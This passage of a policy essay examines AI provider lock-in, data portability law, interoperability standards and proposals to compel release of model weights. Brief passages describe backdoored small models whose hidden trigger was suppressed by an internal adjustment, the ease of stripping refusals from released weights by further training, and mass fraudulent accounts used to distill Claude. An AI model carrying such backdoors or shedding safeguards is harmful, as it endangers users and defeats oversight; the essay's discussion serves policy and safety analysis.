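| 5 | Adapt the prompts and repeat the test until the answers are good enough | 7 |
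| 6 | Fine-tune the new provider's model on the original examples | 4 |
| 7 | Run both systems side by side, then move customers over in stages | 4 |
| | Total | 25 |

Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that a program can find passages similar to a question. Each embedding model produces its own kind of list, so the retailer cannot search its old lists with a new model. Replacing the lists is cheap if the retailer kept the original text. At 300 tokens each, the passages total 60 million tokens, which would cost $6 to embed at $0.10 per million.

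At $600 a day, the 25 days cost $15,000. If the new provider saved the retailer $1,000 a month, the move would pay for itself in 15 months. A retailer that already had a test and used no fine-tuned model would need 16 days and break even in under 10 months. Identical API formats would save only the day in step 2.

Published migrations have taken roughly as long. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first move to a new model version, but that a structured procedure with a reusable set of tests cut this to a couple of weeks. Coding agents can now do much of the work in steps 2 to 5, so the labour should shrink further, though staff still have to decide which answers are acceptable. Either way, the retailer could finish within 90 days, but not within the five days Windsurf had.

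### Same request, different answer

Adapting prompts takes so long because two models can accept the same request and respond differently. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) tested how reliably agents followed their rules under pressure when the underlying model changed. Compliance was 97.1% with Google's Gemma, 94.5% with DeepSeek and 93.8% with GLM. Moving from Gemma to GLM would raise the share of broken rules from 2.9% to 6.2%, so an assistant that issues refunds would make more than twice as many mistakes.

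Studies disagree about how well prompts optimised for one model work on others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that transferred prompts raised the new model's average accuracy on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairings and lowered it in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found mostly neutral or negative effects on a test of reading and inference, with an average accuracy change of −1.4%. A prompt that explains the task well probably helps any model, while one that corrects a particular model's tendencies may make another perform worse. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) fits this explanation, since its optimised prompts usually helped other models too, but helped most on the model they were made for.

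In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), prompts that the researchers had shortened for one model usually worked on others, but one failed on all five other models. A business that relies on one important prompt therefore can't count on the average result, and can only find out whether its prompt works on a new model by running a test. That test is the most valuable thing the business can take from one provider to the next. The business already owns it, so no law is needed to provide access.

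### Interfaces that spread without an order

Competitors copied OpenAI's API format voluntarily. In this format, an application sends the name of a model and a list of messages, each marked as coming from the developer, the user or the assistant, and receives the next message. Google and Anthropic accept requests in this format as well as their own, and common programs for running open-weight models also accept it. Entrants had a reason to adopt it because developers could then try their models by changing a few lines of code.

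OpenAI alone decides how its format develops, and other providers' versions do not always support the newest or most specialised functions. A developer who relies on one provider's way of storing files or reusing long prompts has to rewrite that code when switching. Models that use the same format can also give different answers.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared protocol for connecting AI models to tools and data. Linking 5 assistants to 20 tools could take 100 connectors without a shared protocol, but takes only 25 adapters with one, because each assistant and each tool needs just one. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. In December 2025, Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, which is a non-profit that looks after open-source projects.

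MCP describes how to call a tool, but it does not require anyone to offer one. The owner of a calendar program can decline to support MCP, and a phone company can still reserve the wake word for its own assistant. MCP also does not define how to move a user's memories to another service.

Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different companies pass work to each other. An agent publishes a card that lists what it can do, and another agent sends it a task and receives progress reports and results. For example, a travel company's agent could ask an airline's agent to change a booking without being told which model that agent runs on. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. A2A is designed to hide each agent's memory and inner workings, so it helps agents cooperate but does not help a user replace one with another.

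Voluntary standards have therefore gone furthest where openness makes every provider's product more useful. Providers attract customers by connecting their models to more tools, but offering a complete export of memories makes it easier for customers to leave. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) proposes using MCP to standardise how applications share memory, with a hub that would hold a user's conversations, summaries and embeddings. If independent memory services did not take off, it suggests considering penalties for companies that lock in a user's context. The paper is right that the main difficulty is commercial, though only applications with the same embedding model could use the hub's embeddings.

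Imports need less legal help, since a new provider wants the customer. Google, Meta and Anthropic all built theirs without an order.

### What portability laws cover

Existing laws were designed for other services, and few of them clearly reach the notes an assistant writes about its user.

| Law or bill | Does it bind AI assistants? | Does it cover inferred memories? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 20 | Yes, when they process personal data by consent or contract | No, only data the user provided or the service observed |
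| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(9) | Only if the Commission designates them | Unclear |
| EU Data Act | Probably | Probably, unless they reveal a provider's trade secrets |
| Utah's Digital Choice Act | No, it covers social media | No |
| ACCESS Act (US bills) | Not under the 2019 bill, possibly under the 2021 one | Doubtful under the 2019 bill, largely for a regulator to settle under the 2021 one |

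Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people receive personal data they have "provided" in a structured, machine-readable format and have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. European privacy regulators count observed behaviour as provided, but not a company's conclusions about a person. The right therefore covers a message that says "I have a job interview on Monday", but not an assistant's note that the user "worries about work". The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) points out that the assistant's answers may also fall outside the right.

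A separate right of access in Article 15 covers inferences about a person, but it does not require companies to provide them in a format that another assistant could use. California has a similar gap. Its attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can demand the inferences a company has drawn about them, but the state's rule on portable formats applies to information obtained from the consumer.

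Direct transfer has also remained rare. *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), from the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), describes it as a work in progress, with few exceptions, and says technical difficulty is probably not the reason. DTI is a non-profit that Apple, Google and Meta support.

Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act is stronger where it applies. A gatekeeper must provide free, continuous and real-time access to data that the user supplied or that was "generated through the activity of the end user". An assistant's notes arguably come from that activity, but the text does not mention inferences. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reports that thousands of people use the tools for this access and that about 40 outside companies have connected to them. One of those companies, Fabric, turns records from the big platforms into context for AI agents. So far, the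 duty helps people bring their data to an assistant. It will help them take data out of an assistant only when the Commission designates that assistant under the Act.

Apple and Google are also building a way to move messages, photos, passwords and app data between iPhones and Android phones, and released a test version in December 2025. Both companies had to let users export their data, and both gain customers when users can import it, so they had reason to build export and import together. Providers of AI assistants could do the same if several of them had to allow exports at once.

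For businesses, the EU's Data Act matters more. Since September 2025 it has let customers of cloud and similar services leave with at most two months' notice. The provider normally has 30 days to complete the switch, and from 12 January 2027 it cannot charge for the switch. A model rented over the internet probably counts as such a service, though lawmakers wrote the definition with cloud computing in mind.

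The customer can take the inputs and outputs that its use of the service generated, directly or indirectly. That should include conversation logs and probably stored memories, but the Act excludes material protected as a provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. The retailer could recover its training examples, but the provider would have a good argument for keeping the fine-tuned weights. Providers of basic computing power must help customers achieve equivalent results with a new supplier. Other services only have to offer open interfaces and usable exports, so nobody has to make the retailer's prompts work with a new supplier.

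In November 2025 the Commission proposed to relax these rules for contracts signed by 12 September 2025. The proposal would exempt services that a provider had largely customised for one client, and services from small and mid-sized providers, but the ban on switching charges would still apply to both. A fine-tuned assistant could qualify for the first exemption, although customised services are the hardest to leave.

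American proposals started with social media. Utah passed its Digital Choice Act in 2025, and several other states have considered similar laws. The ACCESS Act, first introduced in 2019, would have required very large platforms to offer portability and interoperability, but Congress has not passed it. The 2019 bill covered data that a communications platform had collected directly. The 2021 version named digital assistants among the possible platforms and left much of the definition of data to the Federal Trade Commission. In March 2026, DTI noted that states had introduced more than 1,100 AI bills in 2025, and said it was easy to imagine portability becoming part of that effort.

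### Requiring a result without fixing a format

DTI has published a common format for AI conversations, which covers messages, context and metadata. Its *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) describes moving chat histories as manageable, but finds it much less clear where an agent's personal data is held. An agent consists of a model and a "harness", the surrounding software that holds memory, tools, files and permissions. Engineers are still changing which functions the model handles and which the harness handles.

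A legally required API format could quickly become outdated. A regulator that set one in 2023 would have chosen a format built around text messages. Assistants can now also use tools and work on long tasks, and OpenAI introduced a different API format for new applications in March 2025. A mandatory format might also favor the largest providers, because they would have the most engineers on the committee that wrote it.

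AI makes a fixed format less necessary than it was for telephones or file servers. DTI's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) suggests that an importing assistant may be able to interpret data in any format. That argument is good for notes and conversations, where a small misunderstanding does little harm, but weaker for permissions or automatic payments, where an error could cost money. Even a capable importer needs some warning of changes to export files, and providers may make these without notice, according to Portable AI Memory's community guide *OpenAI / ChatGPT*.

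The law could instead specify the result providers must deliver. The largest providers should have to export conversations, custom instructions and every stored memory, including notes the system wrote itself, in a documented, machine-readable form. Each memory should come as plain text with its date. DTI's *AI & Data Portability* similarly treats personal data used to customise a service as portable, but not training data or model weights.

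A regulator could test this without reading any source code. It could create an account, teach the assistant 100 facts and preferences over several weeks, and move the export to a rival. If the rival could use 90 of them, the export would be working well. If it could use only 40, the regulator would compare the file with the original account to see whether the old provider had left out the other 60 or the new one had failed to read them. This test would require only an ordinary user's skills, whereas Microsoft's monitors needed engineers to build prototypes from thousands of pages of documentation.

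### Other people in the conversation

A chat history contains private information about other people as well as its owner. If a user asks how to support a depressed sister, the chat includes information about the sister's health, and importing it into another service gives that information to a second company. The first company still has its copy unless the user deletes it. Article 20 of the GDPR says that portability must not harm the rights of others, but it doesn't specify how a provider should apply this to thousands of informal conversations.

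Blocking the export would be a mistake, because the user could still copy the chats from the screen. The greater danger is how the new provider uses them. Google states on its import page that it uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. The sister did not agree to that, and the user may not have noticed it. A sensible rule would bar providers from training on imported conversations unless the user opts in, and even then would require them to leave out passages about other people as far as possible.

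Users also need a way to transfer only part of their chat history. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, has built Selective Memory, a tool that reads a ChatGPT or Claude export on the user's own computer. It flags conversations about subjects such as health, money and location, and lets the user remove or redact them before an import. Tech and Social Cohesion notes that the prototype requires some technical skill and that its categories may miss local dangers, such as a record of protest activity found on a phone at a checkpoint. Simple keyword rules will also miss a sensitive story that contains none of the keywords.

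Providers could build the same choice into their export and import screens, where far more people would use it, but they should not be allowed to turn it into an obstacle to switching. Someone with 2,000 conversations will not review them one by one, so the screen should offer a few broad choices, such as moving only work projects or only the past year's conversations, and let the user check the doubtful cases.

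## Could a company be ordered to release its model?

Even a perfect export leaves the model with the provider. A customer with its own copy could avoid depending on that provider, but no court or competition authority appears to have ordered a company to hand over its model. American regulators have instead ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete models it had developed with its users' pictures.

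### What corresponds to source code

Anyone with a program's source code and ordinary tools can build the program, but no single part of an AI model is enough to rebuild the model. A developer can also publish a model's weights and keep its training data secret. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, therefore want lawmakers to consider each part separately.

| Part | What it is | What a rival could do with it alone |
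|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The design of the model, such as the number of layers and how they connect | Build an untrained model of the same shape |
| Training code | The program that sets the weights | Train a model, if it has data and chips |
| Training data | The text, images and graded answers the model learned from | Train a different model, if it has chips |
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | Run and adapt the model, if it knows the architecture |
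| Inference code | The program that loads the weights and produces answers | Run other models, perhaps faster or more cheaply |

In its basic form, training code has the model predict the next word of a passage, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. A simple version takes a few hundred lines, and good ones are free online. A leading developer's version would contain tricks that save computing time, but only a company with thousands of chips and its own data could gain much from them. Publishing the code would therefore help large rivals more than start-ups. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect tight control over complementary assets, such as specialised infrastructure, to keep the market concentrated.

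Weights give a rival much more, because the expensive training is already done. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A rival could load it onto rented chips and start selling answers within days. Free inference code already exists for common architectures. Nobody can read the weights to find out why the model answers as it does, but a developer can change its behaviour by training it further.

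The competitor also needs permission to use the model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) contrasts Meta's Llama 3.1 with DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download either, but DeepSeek used the permissive MIT licence, while Meta wrote its own, which requires the very largest companies to request separate approval. An order to release weights would therefore have to set the licence as well. The order could use definitions from a draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball. An "open-weights release" provides only the weights for download, an "open-source release" adds the code and training data under a recognised open licence, and "hosted inference" lets customers use the model through an API or other interface.

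### Proposals to compel access

The closest official proposal came in the American search case against Google. The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Remedy Framework* (2024), filed two months after Google lost, listed remedies that the federal and state governments were considering. One would have made Google open the data and models it used for search, including those behind its AI features, "in whole or through an API". Opening a model "in whole" could have meant handing over its weights. Judge Mehta's eventual order did not cover models. He was not convinced that search data had given Gemini an advantage, so it would have been hard to argue that Gemini's weights were a benefit of the violation.

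Without an earlier violation, a competitor would have to show that refusing access was itself illegal. Zapata Sevilla examines that claim under EU law in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*. The claim depends on one closed model becoming so dominant that other software companies cannot compete without it. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) thought the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve the market more cheaply than several. So far, though, several companies make models of similar quality.

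Zapata Sevilla wants a strict test, under which a refusal is illegal only if its sole explanation is excluding competitors. Evidence could include giving up short-term profit, as in *Aspen Skiing*. He wrote in 2024, before the *Android Auto* judgment made such claims easier when a platform was built for outsiders to use. He also warns that a new access law could make antitrust claims easier, because under *Slovak Telekom* (2021) a company with a statutory duty to provide access loses the protection of the strict *Bronner* test. But even a successful claimant would probably get only the use of the model, which an API can provide. Scholars he cites raised the possibility of compulsory licences for models used as research tools, but noted that alternative models could make such licences unjustifiable.

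Most proposals for compulsory licensing in AI concern the works that developers train on. Plagiarism Today's *Is Compulsory Licensing for AI the Future?* (2025) describes an Indian government paper that would let developers train on any lawfully accessed work in return for a fixed share of their AI revenue. ProMarket published a similar proposal for a "compulsory access license". Both could help new developers enter the market, but neither would require a company to release its model. The programmer Hong Minhee, quoted in *Histomat of F/OSS*, wants free-software licences to stop companies from training proprietary models on free code. The Indian plan would not let authors impose that condition, because they could not opt out.

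### A small copy of each large model

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for compulsory release. Within one to three months of launching a leading model, a company would have to publish the weights of a much smaller one, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The company would train the small model on the same data and then teach it to imitate the large one. Anyone could use the small model under a permissive licence. The scheme would be voluntary for the first year and compulsory afterwards, with fines or a suspension of new releases for companies that did not comply.

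The purpose is safety research. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers studied small models with a back door, a hidden trigger that caused harmful behaviour. They found an adjustment to one model's internal calculations that suppressed the behaviour, then converted the adjustment for two larger models. There, the trigger went from working almost every time to less than 5% of the time. But these models were only three and six times the size of the first, and the proposal would require such results to transfer to models 20 to 200 times larger.

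Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of a large model's training budget. That is probably too low, because training on the same data takes computing power roughly in proportion to a model's size. Even the smallest permitted analog would therefore need about 0.5% of that budget, or $500,000 for a $100 million training run, which is still affordable.

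The proposal would do less for competition. Upadhyay and colleagues intend the small model to be too weak to replace the large one commercially, which protects the developer but gives customers no real substitute. They also cite research in which compression reduced a model's capability by less than 2%. If that held for the small models in their proposal, rivals could sell them, and developers would lose that protection. The size limit therefore can't guarantee that a model is useful for research and also safe for the developer's business.

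### Public money, escrow and hosted access

A government can make release a condition of its support. Nobel and colleagues list government investment as one way to promote openness. In 2025 Swiss public institutions released the weights, training code and details of the data for Apertus, a model trained on a public supercomputer. A company that accepts a grant on such terms has agreed to release its model, which avoids most disputes about property. But companies that can raise billions privately may decline the money.

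Under escrow, the provider would deposit the weights and inference code with a neutral agent, who would release them to customers only if the provider went bankrupt or stopped offering the model. Storage is not a serious obstacle, since Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The main difficulty is deciding what triggers a release. Escrow triggered only by bankruptcy would not have helped Windsurf, because Anthropic was still in business and chose not to supply it.

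Under hosted access, the provider keeps the weights and only has to serve competitors, as the neutrality rules proposed by Ramzanali and Rajan would require. This would have addressed Windsurf's problem more directly than escrow or publication.

### Voluntary release

American policy encourages companies to publish model weights voluntarily. In a September 2025 speech, *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, Gail Slater said as head of the Justice Department's antitrust division that open models remove "a significant barrier to entry" for start-ups (reported in Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says*, 2025). She quoted the White House's AI Action Plan on the value of open models to start-ups, which can use them without depending on a closed provider. But she did not propose to compel release, and she preferred antitrust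 cases against particular companies to rules for the whole industry. She also said that a model is not truly open if one vendor controls it and imposes restrictions. Meta's licence would probably not meet that standard.

Voluntary release has already given customers strong alternatives. The best open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. In March, Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model, to more than a million daily users. It had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (Yuskeselieva, 2026, *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*). A company worried about losing access to Claude could therefore develop its own model without help from a court.

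This supply depends on the publishers' business plans. According to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Alibaba gives away the weights of its Qwen models and also sells access to them through its cloud service. If the leading publishers decided that closed models were more profitable, the case for compulsory release would be much stronger.

### Security after release

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot get them back. It also cannot keep its safeguards in place, because further training can easily remove the model's refusals to help with cyberattacks or bomb-making. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* made this point about SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. The bill could have required Meta to certify that other people's altered versions of its models posed no unreasonable risk. A law that compelled release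 would have to protect the developer from that kind of liability, since the developer would have had no choice about releasing the model.

A developer that holds a model's weights can limit who uses the model and add safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI's outside review that month found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, although the gain in finding them was unclear. If a court had ordered Anthropic to publish Mythos Preview's weights in April, criminals could have used the model before the selected organisations had repaired their systems, and without any of the later safeguards.

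The danger doesn't justify keeping everything secret. Outsiders who can only send questions to a model may miss a back door that they could find by studying its internal calculations. Regulators and approved researchers can look for such faults by examining the weights on the developer's own computers, so the weights don't have to be published. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports on a still lighter measure under consideration in Congress, a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure requirements for the largest models.

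Another possible compromise is to require release after a delay, when defenders have had time to prepare for misuse. This would do little for competition at present. If open-weight models are six months behind the best closed ones and the law requires release after two years, rivals would receive a model 18 months behind what they could already download. A three-month delay would give them a better model than they could download, but would leave defenders far less time to prepare. Delayed release makes more sense for customers who built a product around a particular model and want to keep running it after the provider withdraws it.

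### Secrets, property and investment

Publishing a model's weights would also end their protection as a trade secret, which may be the developer's main legal safeguard. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright because the law requires a human author, though no precedent has settled the question. Closed developers combine intellectual property with contracts, according to ICLE, the research group that opposes early intervention in AI. A licence binds the companies that accept it, but if copyright does not cover weights, the developer may have little claim against a stranger who downloads a leaked copy. Licensing the weights to a few rivals would therefore carry some of the same risk as publishing them.

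In the United States, trade secrets count as property under the Constitution. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing pesticide data it had promised to keep confidential. The government owed nothing for data that Monsanto submitted after the law had made clear that disclosure was possible. A release duty announced before a company trains its model would be easier to defend than one imposed afterwards. The company could still argue that its situation is different, because Monsanto submitted its data to get permission to sell pesticides and selling software requires no such permission.

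Even a company that has broken antitrust law may be owed payment for releasing its model. In *Hartford-Empire* (1945), the US Supreme Court refused to make antitrust violators license their patents for free. AT&T did grant free licences, but under a settlement. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires fair compensation when the state takes property, so a court might have to put a price on model weights that no company has ever sold.

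The effect on investment depends on when the model is released. Suppose a model costs 100 to develop and earns 10 a month above its running costs. Once competitors receive the weights, they drive that margin to zero. Release after six months would leave the developer with a loss of 40, and breaking even would take ten months. If only half of such projects succeeded and the failures earned nothing, each successful model would need 20 months to cover the cost of a failed one as well. Zapata Sevilla similarly argues that critics who say large companies have already recovered their investments tend to leave out failed projects such as Windows Phone and Google Plus.

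Abbott and Marar argue that ordinary antitrust remedies are adequate without sharing mandates. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, adds that digital leaders often lose their position suddenly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone appeared. Those examples are a good reason to wait for evidence of lasting dominance before imposing an irreversible remedy, though they do not show that every leader will fall.

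### Bans on training with a model's outputs

A rival without a model's weights can still send the model many questions and train its own model to answer in the same way, a technique called distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using outputs to develop competing models.

These bans rest mainly on contract, because outputs, like weights, probably do not qualify for copyright. A contract binds the customer who accepted it, but not someone else who trains on answers the customer has posted online. The bans are also hard to enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

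The providers reasonably object to free-riding, because imitation costs far less than the original research. However, a ban on "competing" models can cover much more than imitation. A law firm that pays for a model's answers might want to use them to train a small model that sorts contracts. If its provider also sells legal software, the ban could stop the firm from reducing its dependence on that provider. Switching providers would not help much if the other leading ones had similar terms.

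No competition authority appears to have struck down such a clause. Perhaps no provider is dominant enough for a claim of monopolisation or abuse. But EU law on anticompetitive agreements does not require dominance, and it can consider the combined effect of similar contracts across a market. American courts have sometimes objected to related terms. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce a software company's copyright because its standard licence barred customers from developing competing programs for 99 years. That defence applies to copyright claims, but an AI provider would probably sue for breach of contract.

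Lawmakers have accepted narrower bans. The EU's Data Act gives people access to data from their connected devices but forbids them to use it to develop a competing device. An authority would therefore have a better case for narrowing an output ban than for striking it down. It could let providers prohibit general-purpose copies but require them to let customers train specialised models for their own work. Customers can also use DeepSeek's R1, whose licence allows them to train other models on its outputs.
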